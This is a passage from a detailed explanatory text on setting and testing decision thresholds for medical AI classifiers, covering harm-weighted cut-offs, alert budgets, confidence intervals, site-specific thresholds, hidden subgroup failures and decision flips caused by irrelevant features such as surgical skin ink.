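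In screening, where disease is rare and a positive result only sends someone to a doctor, the index's heavy weighting of misses may be about right. Smits objects only to using the index by default. Even *From blue November to broader diagnosis*, an article that promotes the index, leaves clinicians to decide which error matters more.

The index can be repaired by putting the harms back in. The version in *Estimating the optimal threshold for a diagnostic biomarker* maximises

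sensitivity + R × specificity, where R = (H_FP ÷ H_FN) × (1 − π) ÷ π

This doesn't need calibrated probabilities, so it also works for a score from 0 to 100 like the mammography software's. Lowering that software's threshold from 10 to 4.5 added six or seven false recalls per extra cancer found in the test set. At screening prevalence, the same change finds about three more cancers per 10,000 women and recalls almost 800 more healthy women, or roughly 250 for each extra cancer. A screening programme should lower the threshold only if it considers a missed cancer at least 250 times as harmful as a needless recall, as some people would.

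### Sensitivity floors and alert budgets

A sensitivity floor, such as a requirement that the system find at least 90% of cancers, is easier to explain to a hospital board. The threshold is then set to meet that floor. Van Calster and colleagues object that this approach has no basis in decision theory, because the same floor can require very different thresholds depending on specificity and prevalence.

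The number of false alarms caused by a sensitivity floor can vary between groups of patients. In *Application of a validated prostate MRI deep learning system*, Netzer, Eith and colleagues (2023) tested a system on patients from Heidelberg, where they had developed it, and on two outside collections. With a 90% sensitivity floor, specificity was 71% in Heidelberg, 50% in Düsseldorf and 49% in a public dataset. Raising the floor to 95% in Heidelberg found about six more cancers but caused 36 more false alarms among 134 men. In the public dataset, it found three or four more cancers and caused four more false alarms among 70 men. A 95% floor might therefore be sensible for patients like those in the public dataset but wasteful in Heidelberg, though these numbers are small. The rule suits a hospital that has already worked out how many more false alarms the last few percentage points of sensitivity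 would cause.

A clinic can instead set the threshold by its capacity. If it can see 500 people out of every 10,000, it sets the threshold so that the system flags 500. This is the best use of the appointments if their number is truly fixed and the model ranks patients well. But the number of alerts then stays the same however many people are ill. In the bell-curve model used earlier, with 1% of people sick, a limit of 500 alerts puts the threshold at about 1.70, and the system misses 38 of 100 sick people. If the disease becomes twice as common, the clinic has to raise the threshold slightly, to 1.76, to stay within the limit, even though more people need help, and the system misses 81 of 200.

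Wynants and colleagues suggest a way to account for capacity without a hard limit. Where waiting lists are long, a false alarm also delays someone else's treatment, so it does more harm and the harm-based threshold rises. A hospital can then compare the expected number of alerts with its staffing. If there are too many alerts, it can hire staff, add a cheaper test before the expensive one, or accept a higher threshold, knowing how many patients it will miss.

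A related rule sets the threshold so that the share of people flagged equals the expected prevalence. *Context‐Specific Montreal Cognitive Assessment Cutoffs for Cognitive Impairment in Parkinson's Disease* notes that this makes the numbers of misses and false alarms about equal. The rule is useful for estimating how common a condition is, but the paper advises against it for screening or diagnosis, where the two errors rarely matter equally.

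### Linking sensitivity to workload

To compare these rules, a hospital needs to know the sensitivity and the alert rate at each possible threshold. Ordinary patients include too few sick people to measure sensitivity well, and a test set with extra sick people gives the wrong alert rate. Rudolph, Huemmer and colleagues (2025), in *Threshold optimization in AI chest radiography analysis*, used both kinds of data. They measured sensitivity on 563 chest X-rays, selected to include plenty of disease and read by six radiologists. They then ran the software on 15,786 routine X-rays, a year's worth from one university hospital, and counted how many it would flag at each threshold. The second step needs no radiologist, because alerts can be counted without knowing who is ill.

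They set each threshold at the point where gaining another percentage point of sensitivity would add more than one point to the alert rate. To check the results, a radiologist read 200 inpatient and 200 outpatient X-rays from the routine set. For pleural effusion (fluid around the lungs) in outpatients, the threshold fell from the manufacturer's 0.145 to 0.009. Sensitivity rose from 46.8% to 87.2%, and the alert rate from 10.6% to 44.0%. That is 19 more effusions found and 44 more false alarms among the 200 outpatients. The same rule gave a threshold of 0.033 for inpatients. For lung nodules in inpatients, the rule raised the threshold, and the alert rate dropped from 38.7% to 22.0% with no loss of sensitivity.

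Rudolph and colleagues' rule is closely related to the Youden index, although they present it as an alternative. Their rule finds the threshold at which one more point of sensitivity adds exactly one point to the alert rate. Because the alert rate is an average of the flagged shares of the sick and the well, weighted by prevalence, the flagged share of the well must also rise by one point there, which is where the Youden index peaks. The difference is that the false positives come from the hospital's own routine patients. At that threshold, the next patients flagged are no more likely to be ill than patients picked at random, so Rudolph and colleagues treat it as the lowest threshold anyone could justify. A hospital that wants a working threshold should use the curve of sensitivity against alert rate to choose a higher one.

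The method also assumes that sensitivity on the 563 selected X-rays, all from an emergency department, carries over to routine patients. The check on 400 cases was too small to confirm this for the rarer findings. Only 11 of the 200 inpatients had a nodule that mattered, so "no loss of sensitivity" means the software found 10 of the 11 at both thresholds.

### How many sick patients it takes

A measured sensitivity is only as reliable as the number of sick patients behind it. Suppose a system flags 27 of 30 people with a disease. Its measured sensitivity is 90%, but the 95% interval runs from roughly 74% to 98%. The lower limit is the true sensitivity at which a result of 27 or better would turn up only 2.5% of the time, and the upper limit is the one at which 27 or worse would. If the system flags 180 of 200, the interval narrows to roughly 85% to 94%. For larger samples, a simple approximation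 is good enough:

margin of error ≈ 1.96 × √(sensitivity × (1 − sensitivity) ÷ number of sick patients)

Halving the margin takes four times as many sick patients. Narrowing it to two percentage points around 90% takes about 860.

At 9.0 detected cancers per 1,000 women, a screening service has to screen about 3,300 women to collect 30 cancers and about 22,200 to collect 200. Collecting 200 cancers for each of three makes of mammography machine would require about 67,000 women. Specificity is much easier to measure, because a group of 22,200 women includes about 22,000 healthy ones, enough to estimate a specificity of 87% to within half a percentage point. A hospital will therefore have a precise false alarm rate long before it has a good estimate of how many cancers the system misses.

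Including a larger share of cancer cases in the sample reduces the number of images to store and process. In *Simulating mismatch between calibration and target population in AI for mammography*, Schurz, Solander and colleagues (2025) compared all the Swedish screening examinations they held for one year, about 40,000 including 867 with cancer, with a sample of the same 867 and five times as many healthy examinations. After they reweighted the sample to the true share of cancers, the accuracy figures were nearly the same. But somebody still has to find the cancer cases, and a small clinic can find enough only by going back several years, to images from machines it may no longer own.

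### Tuning data that don't match the clinic

A threshold needs testing on patients whose data weren't used to choose it, because the best threshold for one sample partly reflects chance. The simplest way to do this is to split one dataset at random. Dehbi, Hamou and colleagues (2026) did this with 27,558 images of blood cells in *Deep learning–assisted malaria microscopy with sensitivity-aware threshold optimization*. They chose the threshold on one part by maximising F2, a variant of F1 that gives a missed cell four times the weight of a false alarm in its formula. On a separate part with 2,067 infected cells, the model missed 61 at the new threshold, compared with 177 at the default of 0.5.

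The threshold carried over well, but the way the data was split made that easy. Half the cells in every part were infected, and the public images have no patient identifiers, so cells from one patient could end up in more than one part. The published scores imply about 173 false alarms among the 2,067 healthy cells, so 92% of flagged cells were infected. If only 1% of cells were infected and the error rates stayed the same, about 10% of flagged cells would be infected.

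The pneumonia benchmark *Evaluation Choices Shape Biomedical ML Claims* used a harder test. It trained nine image classifiers on children's chest X-rays, chose a threshold for each by the Youden index on 770 images set aside from the training collection, and tested them on 618 images that the dataset's creators had supplied separately. The chosen thresholds raised mean balanced accuracy from about 0.70 to 0.79, the 0.090 gain mentioned earlier. After threshold tuning, the best and worst of the eight classifiers built on pretrained networks differed by only 0.060 in balanced accuracy.

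Choosing thresholds using the test labels, which isn't a valid method, raised the mean by the further 0.083 to 0.870. That gap measures how badly the tuned thresholds, which were too low, fitted the new images. The model with the highest AUC, 0.974, caught 99.6% of pneumonias at its tuned threshold but cleared only 62.6% of healthy children. The healthy X-rays in the test set evidently differed from those in the training collection, because a simple classifier could tell them apart with an AUC of 0.898. Setting the threshold to flag the expected share of pneumonias recovered most of the loss, reaching 0.863 without any test labels. This method depends on a trustworthy estimate of the prevalence, and the benchmark doesn't recommend it as a general rule.

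Schurz and colleagues measured the effect of this kind of mismatch in breast screening. They set the threshold for each of three AI systems so that it would detect as many cancers per 1,000 women as two radiologists reading together. They did this on both representative and deliberately skewed data, then compared the resulting thresholds on the representative women. Thresholds tuned only on women in their forties detected 19% to 36% more cancers but produced 130% to 232% more false positives. Thresholds tuned on healthy women from early years and cancers from later ones raised false positives by 87% to 130%, mainly because the clinics had changed machines and software in between.

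One of the skewed datasets left out women with the densest breasts, a small group. Most checks would have missed the problem because leaving them out made no significant difference to any system's AUC, but the resulting thresholds still raised false positives by 27% to 35%. Part of that increase probably comes from setting the target as a fixed number of detected cancers per 1,000 women. The sample without these women had a smaller share of cancers, so reaching the target took a sensitivity of 58%, compared with 54% when they were included. A hospital that sets its target this way needs tuning data with the right share of cancers as well as the right mix of women.

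The target also depends on how long the researchers wait for cancers to appear. When Schurz and colleagues counted only cancers diagnosed within a year of the mammogram, the radiologists' sensitivity was 93%, but when they counted those diagnosed within three years, it was 54%. With a short follow-up, most of the known cancers are ones a radiologist spotted. A hospital that set its software to match the 93% would need a very low threshold and would get many false alarms.

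The machine's manufacturer had the largest effect, and the direction of that effect is hard to predict. In Sweden, thresholds tuned on GE images raised false positives on Philips images by 63% to 442%, but in Switzerland, Blum and colleagues found that Philips images produced the fewest alerts.

### One threshold everywhere, or one per site

The first argument for a single threshold is fairness. If the scores are calibrated and the harms are the same, two women with the same risk should get the same decision wherever they live. Local prevalence, which Boulanger lists among the reasons a threshold doesn't transfer between sites, affects a threshold chosen to maximise F1 but is not part of the cost-based formula. When a disease becomes more or less common, the hospital should correct the probabilities and leave the threshold unchanged.

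A shared threshold can also be set using data from far more sick patients than any one site has, and the published evidence about a product usually applies to the threshold its maker chose. Thresholds tuned on a study's own sample may not generalise, as *Breast cancer detection accuracy of AI in an entire screening population* acknowledges about its cut-offs, and the risk is greater with a small clinic's sample. A clinic that sets its threshold to flag 27 of its 30 cancers could have a true sensitivity anywhere from 74% to 98%.

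The argument for local thresholds is that scores often aren't comparable between groups of patients. Netzer and colleagues found no significant difference in AUC between three groups, all scanned on machines from one manufacturer, but still had to adjust the threshold for each group to reach the intended sensitivity. Rudolph and colleagues' rule gave different thresholds for inpatients and outpatients within one hospital. Harms and capacity also vary. For example, a needless referral does more harm where the waiting list is six months long.

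The two positions are easier to reconcile if the harm ratio and the score threshold are treated separately. A screening programme can agree on one harm ratio for all its sites, but the score threshold that applies it may have to differ between them, because a score of 10 may not mean the same on images from different scanners. If the manufacturer and the regulator allow a site to depart from the shared threshold, the decision should depend on how many local cases it has. If the shared threshold is meant to catch 90% of cancers, a site where it catches 25 of 30 has little reason to change it, because the confidence interval (65% to 94%) includes the target. If it catches only 20 of 30, the whole interval (47% to 83%) is below the target, and the site needs to find out why.

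## Testing whether the model responds to illness it has not seen

A site where the model catches 27 of 30 cancers has tested it only on the kinds of cancer those 30 women had. The site can't tell from this result how the model would score other kinds. Finding out requires testing the model on illness it has not seen. Researchers do this by altering the records of healthy patients until they describe sick ones, or by keeping a disease out of the training data and then testing on it. For rare forms of a disease that do appear in the test data, they break down the ordinary test results by subtype.

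### What a held-out test set leaves out

Developers usually set aside 10% to 15% of their data at random and test on that. A random part resembles the whole, so an illness that is missing from the training data is almost always missing from the test data too. Let q be the share of sick patients in the test set who have an unfamiliar form of the disease. Then

measured sensitivity = (1 − q) × sensitivity to familiar forms + q × sensitivity to the unfamiliar form

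If q is zero, the last term disappears, and the sensitivity to the unfamiliar form could be anything from 0 to 100%. A small q provides little more information. If 1% of sick patients have the unfamiliar form, a test set with 200 sick patients will include two of them on average, and there is a 13% chance that it will include none. If the model misses both, measured sensitivity drops by at most one percentage point, which is less than the margin of error of about four points at 90% sensitivity.

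### Constructed patients

In *Low responsiveness of machine learning models to critical or deteriorating health conditions*, Pias, Afrose and colleagues (2025) created patient cases that were missing from the data to test models that use 48 hours of intensive-care readings to predict whether a patient will die in hospital. Their main training data came from MIMIC-III, a public collection of Boston hospital records. Of the 21,139 cases, 13.2% ended in death.

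Three models were tested most thoroughly. Logistic regression adds up weighted summaries of the readings. An LSTM (long short-term memory network) is a neural network that reads the record hour by hour. A channel-wise LSTM processes each vital sign separately before combining them.

Pias and colleagues tuned their thresholds, so a default of 0.5 can't explain the results. They recalibrated each model on validation data and tried every threshold from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.01. Of the three thresholds with the best F1 for deaths, they kept the one with the highest balanced accuracy, then averaged over three trained copies of the model. The threshold was 0.22 in the tests they plotted.

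The researchers built most of the test cases from five real patients who had survived with healthy readings. They replaced one vital sign, such as the breathing rate, with 48 hourly values scattered around a chosen level, left everything else unchanged, and repeated this for every level that occurs in the data. In other cases they changed two to six signs. This gave 177,507 cases: 7,075 with one altered sign, 42,500 with two, 126,950 with several, 970 with altered coma scores, and 12 (from three further patients) in which the patient gradually deteriorates. Because nearly all the cases derive from the same five patients, they are less varied than the total suggests.

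By the paper's overall count, the models missed 66% of the injuries in the constructed cases. The share of critical cases that each model recognised varied a great deal:

| Model | One critical sign | Several critical signs | Gradual deterioration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 37.7% | 6.2% | 4 of 12 |
| LSTM | 37.8% | 45.7% | 8 of 12 |
| Channel-wise LSTM | 22.4% | 69.3% | 4 of 12 |

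The channel-wise LSTM estimated an average risk of 0.05 for very fast breathing and at most 0.08 for a body temperature below 34 °C. Its score barely changed with blood glucose or blood oxygen, so lowering the threshold cannot pick out patients with abnormal levels of either. The plain LSTM was the only one of the three models whose risk estimate rose for both very low and very high systolic blood pressure, but it missed low oxygen, slow breathing, high fever and abnormal glucose.

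Logistic regression's risk estimate can only rise or only fall as a reading increases, so it can rise for dangerously low values or for dangerously high ones, but not for both. When Pias and colleagues raised six signs into their critically high ranges at once, the model's estimated risk of death fell in every case.

The coma scores gave the strangest results. The Glasgow Coma Scale rates eye opening from 1 to 4, speech from 1 to 5 and movement from 1 to 6, and lower scores are worse. For a patient with perfect eye and speech scores, the channel-wise LSTM predicted a 58% risk of death when the movement score was 3 but 1% when it was 1. The plain LSTM also predicted lower risk for some severe injuries than for moderate ones. A patient's predicted risk could therefore fall below the alert threshold as their condition worsened. Logistic regression did best on this test, predicting a risk of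 at least 30% for every severe injury.

Rebalancing the training data, a common remedy when deaths are rare, helped little. Pias and colleagues tried two methods that add artificial deaths (SMOTE and AdaSyn) and one that gives real deaths more weight. With SMOTE, the LSTM still gave low risks to patients with critically high breathing rates, temperatures and blood pressures. AdaSyn improved the response to high blood pressure but did poorly on the other tests. Reweighting helped slightly with low blood pressure in a second hospital collection but made results worse in the first. All three methods rely on the recorded deaths, which cover only a narrow range of readings. A transformer, a newer and larger type of network, responded more strongly than the LSTM but still missed very slow breathing and high fever.

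### Whether the constructed patients are a fair test

There is good reason to distrust the 66%, because doctors reviewed only 18 of the 177,507 cases. Pias and colleagues inferred the other labels from medical reference ranges. They counted a patient whose reading stayed in a critical range as a death. With the threshold at 0.22, a "correct" answer meant an estimated risk of at least 22%, although only 13% of the real patients died. A patient with one persistently abnormal reading but otherwise perfect health may well have a true risk below 22%, in which case the model was right not to alert.

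The same paper's cancer tests show that such labels can be badly wrong. Pias and colleagues also tested models of five-year survival after breast cancer, and counted every constructed case with a tumour of grade 2, 3 or 4 as a likely death. When they took patients who had survived and changed only the grade, the model raised an alert for 7.4% of the grade 3 cases, which they scored as a failure. But in the registry they used, 81% of patients with grade 3 tumours survived (66,121 of 81,749). The constructed cases also included tumours up to 986 mm across, larger than any real breast tumour, because the registry's values ranged that high.

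Real illness also changes several signs together. A patient whose blood oxygen stays dangerously low for two days will usually breathe faster and have a racing heart, so a record with low oxygen and otherwise normal signs looks more like a faulty sensor. Some of the coma scores are just as odd, including one that describes a patient who talks normally but doesn't open their eyes or move at all. By a standard measure of distance between datasets, the cases with several altered signs were 33.4 from the training data, compared with 12.4 for ordinary test patients. Pias and colleagues accept that poor performance was to be expected at that distance, but argue that a hospital still can't tolerate it because such patients could arrive.

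The 12 deteriorating cases have a different weakness. Pias and colleagues made them by changing the readings in the direction that most increased the LSTM's error (its gradient) until each case came close to the LSTM's decision boundary. The LSTM's average risks of 0.22 to 0.23 are therefore near the threshold largely because of how the cases were made, and its result of 8 out of 12 probably overstates how well it recognises deterioration.

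Some of the findings hold despite these limitations. We can compare two versions of the same patient without knowing the true risk. If the only change is for the worse, the score should not fall, so a drop from 58% to 1% is a fault whatever the correct score is. (An alert, talking patient who cannot move is unusual but possible, for example after a spinal injury.) Doctors did confirm the labels of the 12 deteriorating cases, and the three models together made only 16 of the 36 possible detections. The LSTM's internal responses were also flat. For most signs, the average activity of its units differed by only 0.01 to 0.04 between normal and critical readings, on a scale from 0 to 1.

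So the 66% is a poor guide to how many real patients such a model would miss, but the method finds faults that ordinary testing does not. For example, XGBoost and AdaBoost, two widely used decision-tree methods, did well on the original test data, but their predictions hardly changed when the constructed patients got worse.

### Withheld diseases

A table of vital signs is easy to alter, but an X-ray is hard to alter convincingly. For images, researchers can instead remove a disease from the training data and test the model on real patients diagnosed with it, so that only the gap in the training data is artificial.

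Shi, Malhi and colleagues (2021), in *CheXseen*, ran this test on a Stanford collection of 224,316 chest X-rays. They kept three common findings (fluid around the lungs, an enlarged heart and consolidation, in which the air spaces fill up) and removed every training image that showed any of six others, including fractures, collapsed lungs and lung lesions. They then measured how well the model could tell diseased X-rays from normal ones in a test set of 500 studies.

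On images that showed only withheld diseases, the AUC was 0.937, compared with 0.957 for a model trained on everything. The abstract's claim that such models "tend to falsely classify" unseen diseases as no disease is stronger than these numbers support. The model still ranked most of the unfamiliar images above the normal ones, presumably because many chest diseases look somewhat alike. Still, in the bell-curve model used earlier, with a threshold that gives 90% specificity, this fall in AUC would raise the number of missed patients from about 13 to 19 in every 100 patients with disease. Shi and colleagues reported no sensitivity at a fixed threshold, so the real figure could be higher or lower.

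Shi and colleagues found an AUC of 0.997 when a withheld disease appeared alongside a familiar one, so a test set full of patients with several conditions will hide the problem. When they put the images of the six withheld diseases back into training without naming the diseases, the AUC returned to 0.957. Apparently it was enough to include these images among the examples of "not normal", which is an easy repair for a developer who has unusual cases but too few to label as separate diseases.

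Skin disease offers many more conditions to withhold. *Does Your Dermatology Classifier Know What It Doesn't Know?* (Roy, Ren and colleagues, 2021) used 14,427 cases, about 80% of them from 26 common conditions. The rest were spread over 199 rare conditions, some with a single case. A developer could copy the way the researchers split the data. They divided the rare conditions between training, validation and test sets so that no condition appeared in more than one, and reserved 65 of them for testing. They also kept each patient in one set only, and balanced the sets for skin type and for the danger of leaving the conditions untreated.

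Their question was slightly different from Shi's. They wanted the system to detect unfamiliar conditions and pass those cases to a doctor, a safeguard that belongs with monitoring. *Does Your Medical Image Classifier Know What It Doesn't Know?*, a summary by two of the researchers, Roy and Ren (2022), reports an AUC of 0.794 for telling unseen conditions from common ones, up from 0.756 with an earlier method. This means that in about one in five comparisons between an unseen condition and a common one, the model rated the common one as more unfamiliar. The rare conditions were about 20% of cases, so a clinic would encounter this weakness every day.

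### Atypical breast lesions at a fixed threshold

A model can also underreact to a disease that was in its training data if there were few examples or the labels didn't identify them. Hernandez, Herrera and colleagues studied this in November 2026 with current models and a fixed threshold, in *Where slide-level foundation-model classifiers fail on atypical breast lesions*. They looked at flat epithelial atypia and atypical ductal hyperplasia, two kinds of abnormal breast tissue that fall between harmless and cancerous. The diagnosis matters because it often leads to surgery or preventive treatment.

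Hernandez and colleagues used 547 microscope slides from 189 patients, 89 of them labelled atypical. Four large networks, which other groups had trained on huge slide collections, converted the images into numbers, and a smaller classifier used those numbers to diagnose each slide. The researchers then set a triage threshold to catch at least 94% of the slides that were atypical or worse. It caught 95%, at a specificity of 48% to 53%.

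The misses were concentrated in the atypical slides. Depending on the network, 15% to 20% of the 41 slides with flat epithelial atypia fell below the threshold (about six to eight slides), as did 8% to 15% of the 48 with atypical ductal hyperplasia (about four to seven). A hospital relying on the headline figure would expect to miss one slide in 20, but the rate for flat epithelial atypia was three to four times as high. A second opinion from another network would be unlikely to help much, because all four networks got the diagnosis itself (benign, atypical or malignant) wrong on the same 40% of atypical slides, compared with 6% of benign slides.

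Some slides may have scored above the threshold for the wrong reason. Hernandez and colleagues digitally deleted the lesion behind each slide's label. This lowered the relevant score for slides with early cancer (carcinoma in situ), but not for atypical slides. The model was apparently scoring something else in the tissue, much as the mammography software recalled a woman for the wrong spot. However, the experts had outlined only representative lesions, so some atypical tissue may have remained after the deletion. The team also built test cases by inserting real pieces of atypical tissue into benign slides. Eight pieces of atypical ductal hyperplasia raised the model's probability of cancer by 0.20, but its probability of atypia by only 0.06. The effect of flat epithelial atypia shrank as the amount of surrounding benign tissue increased.

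The labels caused part of the problem. Each slide was labeled with its most severe lesion, so only 39% of the slides with outlined atypical ductal hyperplasia had that label, and most of the rest counted as cancer. When Hernandez and colleagues trained separate classifiers on the outlined lesions, one for each pair of diagnoses, performance improved on all four of the distinctions they tested around atypia. The images already contained the information, but including it in the score required new labels and new training.

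At a second hospital, the same threshold caught 97% to 100% of the slides that were atypical or worse, but specificity dropped to between 0% and 7%. The system cleared at most three or four of the 50 benign slides. A model that flags everyone will pass a sensitivity test for almost any illness. Choosing a new threshold on 100 local slides, with a target of 90% sensitivity, raised specificity to only 23% to 45%.

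Ranking had also failed in some comparisons, where usual ductal hyperplasia, which is harmless, tended to score higher than atypical ductal hyperplasia (AUCs of 0.21 to 0.41). These four AUCs come from 19 slides, and only two are clearly worse than chance.

### Subgroups hidden in the average

The slide study could break its results down because experts had named the lesions, but often nobody has done this. A label such as "lung cancer" covers several diseases that look different and have different consequences, so an average over the label can hide a poor result on one of them. This problem is usually called hidden stratification, the name Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019) gave it in *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*.

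Their best-known example is pneumothorax, in which air escapes into the space around a lung and the lung collapses. Doctors treat it with a chest drain, a tube that shows up clearly on an X-ray. A radiologist reviewing the errors of a model trained on a public collection of 112,120 chest X-rays noticed that many of the missed cases had no drain. The team then labelled the test images for drains and measured an AUC of 0.94 for pneumothorax with a drain and 0.77 without. The overall AUC was 0.87 because 80% of the cases had a drain.

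The model had partly learned to detect the treatment, a chest drain. Patients with a drain are already under care, so a missed diagnosis is most dangerous for those without one. Using the drain as a shortcut gives too much weight to the tube and too little to the collapsed lung, which makes the model likely both to raise false alarms when a drain is present and to miss collapsed lungs when it is absent.

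The same problem appeared in a milder form in a hip fracture model with an AUC of 0.994. The model caught 98.1% of 643 fractures, so it missed about 12. Its sensitivity was 91% for the 81 "cervical" fractures, one type of break in the neck of the thigh bone, which means it missed about seven of them. This type made up an eighth of all fractures but more than half of the misses. Sensitivity was 90% for the 38 fractures that a radiologist described as subtle.

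Subgroups can also be based on how likely each finding seemed before the X-ray, rather than on type of disease. *Revisiting Performance Claims for Chest X-Ray Models Using Clinical Context* sorted patients this way.

That 2025 paper applied one threshold, set for 95% specificity overall, to every patient. The model found 19% of the pneumothoraces in the quarter of patients least expected to have one, and 61% in the quarter most expected to. The paper's table labels these figures specificity, but they are almost certainly sensitivities. The lower figure is imprecise, with an interval from 6% to 35%, but the two intervals don't overlap. The model did worst where a doctor was least likely to be looking for a pneumothorax, perhaps because unexpected cases are smaller and harder to see, or lack clues such as drains.

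Oakden-Rayner and colleagues compared three ways of finding such groups. Specialists can list the subtypes in advance and label the test set accordingly, which is thorough but misses any subtype they don't think of. An auditor can look for patterns in the errors, which is how the drains were discovered, though a rare and dangerous subtype may produce too few errors to notice. Software can also group the cases by the network's internal numbers and compare error rates. This worked for the drains, which appeared in 17% of the images in the high-error group and 84% in the low-error group, but it failed on a collection of bone and joint X-rays.

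Hospitals often break results down by age, sex or scanner because those are in the records, but *Beyond Metadata* (2026) points out that clinically important failures don't always follow these categories. Automatic grouping can also miss a failing group, according to *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026). Training pushes a network to discard differences that seem irrelevant to the label, so its internal numbers may no longer contain the difference that separates the failing group.

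Averages can also mislead a hospital that is choosing between models. Suppose model A beats model B by 20 percentage points on a quarter of the patients and loses by 5 points on the rest. A is 1.25 points ahead overall but is the worse choice for three patients in four. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, looked for this pattern in real data. They trained 1,800 models on four chest X-ray collections and tested them on 71,433 images from a fifth. Across all the new images, models that did better on familiar data also tended to do better on the new data (correlation 0.86). The researchers then used an algorithm to look for a large subset of the new images on which this relationship was reversed. It found a subset of 55,000 images, about three quarters of the total, with a correlation of −0.60.

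MIT's *Why it's critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics* quotes Marzyeh Ghassemi, one of the researchers, as saying that the best average model "could be the worst model for 6-75 percent of the new data". The range covers seven datasets, from 6% for pictures of everyday objects in different artistic styles to 75% for chest X-rays. Two sets of tumour slides gave 25% and 40%. The study found that better models tended to do worse on these subsets, but it did not show that the top model came last, so the quote goes a little beyond the results.

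An algorithm picked the images to produce a reversal, so the result could be an artefact. Salaudeen and colleagues chose the images using one group of models and checked them on others. Randomly chosen images kept the positive correlation, and the images that models most often got wrong showed almost none, so difficulty alone doesn't explain the reversal. It is less clear what the 55,000 patients have in common. One category of disease of the lung lining was only slightly more common among them, at 68% against 61% overall. The study measured accuracy, which depends on each model's threshold, so some of the reversal could come from badly placed thresholds. The practical lesson for a hospital is to compare models on the patients it most fears missing, because the overall ranking may not hold for them.

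### A test protocol

Testing every subtype is impossible, because there are always more of them. Oakden-Rayner and Dunnmon, in *Improving Medical AI Safety by Addressing Hidden Stratification*, suggest testing those that are both dangerous to miss and likely to be missed because they are rare, subtle or inconsistently labelled. They propose that professional bodies list these subtypes once for each task. Developers of a pneumothorax detector, for example, would then have to report its results on patients without chest drains. *Recommendations on compiling test datasets for evaluating artificial intelligence solutions in pathology* likewise calls for test sets that identify the relevant subsets, and describes subset results as important for approval by the US Food and Drug Administration.

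The evidence above supports four tests, all at the threshold the hospital intends to use:

| Test | Cases | Who labels them | Result that should block deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worsening patients | Real records, altered in steps towards severe illness | Two clinicians confirm that each version is possible and worse than the last | A worse version loses the alert that a milder one received |
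| Clear emergencies | Archived or constructed cases that nobody should miss | Clinicians who have not seen the scores say whether they would want an alert | No alert, and no other safeguard that catches the patient |
| Withheld diseases | Real cases of diseases left out of a test copy of the model | Confirmed diagnoses from the archive | The model flags them no more often than it flags well patients |
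| Dangerous subtypes | Real cases of each subtype on the list | Specialists, with a panel for disputed cases | The whole confidence interval for sensitivity is below the required level |

When clinicians construct test cases, they should jointly change all the signs that the disease would affect, and discard any case describing a patient they could not imagine meeting. They should label each case by answering the question the threshold is used to decide, such as "would you want to be called?", which they can answer even when the outcome is uncertain. Asking "will this patient die?" led to the doubtful labels in the intensive-care study. Borderline diagnoses need more than one expert. Hernandez and colleagues cite a study in which pathologists agreed with the reference diagnosis of atypia only about half the time.

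A hospital can't run the withheld-disease test itself because the test requires retraining the model. The hospital can ask the developer for the results, including the share of well patients flagged at the same threshold, since a system that flags everyone would otherwise pass.

The subtype test needs more cases than most hospitals expect. If the required sensitivity is 90%, even a model that misses none needs at least 36 cases for the lower end of the 95% interval to reach that level. Finding 36 cases of a subtype that makes up 5% of breast cancers would mean screening about 80,000 women, so the hospital or developer has to search archives for that subtype, as Oakden-Rayner and Dunnmon recommend. For many subtypes, the interval will include 90% but extend below it, so the test will not confirm the required sensitivity. The system may still be usable, but nobody should use it to clear patients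 whom no clinician will examine.

A blocked system usually has to go back to the developer for new training data. For obvious emergencies, Pias and colleagues mention a quicker option: putting simple medical rules in front of the model so that those patients never depend on its score. They warn, though, that such rules take a lot of work to write for readings that change over time. The hospital should write down which results would block the system before anyone runs the tests, as Hernandez and colleagues did with their main hypotheses, because it is too easy to decide that a missed patient was unrealistic once the scores are in.

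## Testing whether irrelevant features push patients over the threshold

A hospital can use its existing patient records to test whether a model overreacts to irrelevant features. It changes one feature that should not matter, such as ink on the skin or a typing error in a message, keeps everything else the same, and counts how many decisions change. The hospital doesn't need to know which patients are ill, because the test compares each record only with an altered version of the same record. This makes the test much easier than measuring sensitivity, which takes hundreds of confirmed cases.

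### Counting changed decisions

A decision flips when the original scores below the threshold and the altered version reaches it, or the other way round.

flip rate = (alerts gained + alerts lost) ÷ number of patients

The average change in score is a poor substitute for this count. In the invented example below, a system scores photographs of five harmless moles and raises an alert at 10 or above. The last three columns show the scores after someone adds ink to the skin, lays a ruler beside the mole or crops the photograph.

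| | Original | Ink | Ruler | Cropping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patient 1 | 2 | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| Patient 2 | 5 | 7 | 5 | 5 |
| Patient 3 | 8 | 10 | 8 | 11 |
| Patient 4 | 9 | 11 | 9 | 12 |
| Patient 5 | 14 | 16 | 24 | 9 |
| Average change | | +2 | +2 | 0 |
| Alerts | 1 | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Decisions flipped | | 2 | 0 | 3 |

Ink and the ruler raise the average score by the same amount, but the ruler flips no decisions because it affects only a patient who was already over the threshold. Cropping leaves the average unchanged but flips three of the five decisions. The alert count rises by only one, because two patients gain an alert and one loses one.

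Flips happen to patients who score near the threshold, so the test needs the same mix of patients the clinic sees. A set of textbook cases, all far from the threshold, might show no flips. The test also needs enough patients, because even if none of 300 flips, the true rate could still be about 1%, or 100 decisions in every 10,000 (the upper 95% limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of patients).

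### Ink on the skin

Winkler and colleagues (2019) ran this test in *Association Between Surgical Skin Markings in Dermoscopic Images and Diagnostic Performance*. They photographed 107 benign moles and 23 melanomas with and without violet ink from a surgical marker, then gave both sets of photographs to a neural network already approved in Europe as a medical device.

Without ink, the network correctly classified 90 of the 107 benign moles and detected 22 of the 23 melanomas. With ink, it detected all 23 melanomas but correctly classified only 49 benign moles. False alarms rose from 17 to 58, so at least 41 decisions changed, while the AUC fell only from 0.969 to 0.922.

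Raising the threshold would be a poor fix. The network's AUC of 0.92 matches that of the bell-curve model used earlier, in which a specificity of 84% goes with a sensitivity of 84%. If the network's scores behaved similarly, a threshold high enough to restore specificity on inked skin would miss three or four of the 23 melanomas instead of one. Cropping the ink out of the photographs worked far better. The network then detected every melanoma and correctly classified 104 of the 107 benign moles as benign, more than it had on clean skin. Perhaps other things around the moles had also been causing errors, or perhaps the network did better when the mole filled the frame.

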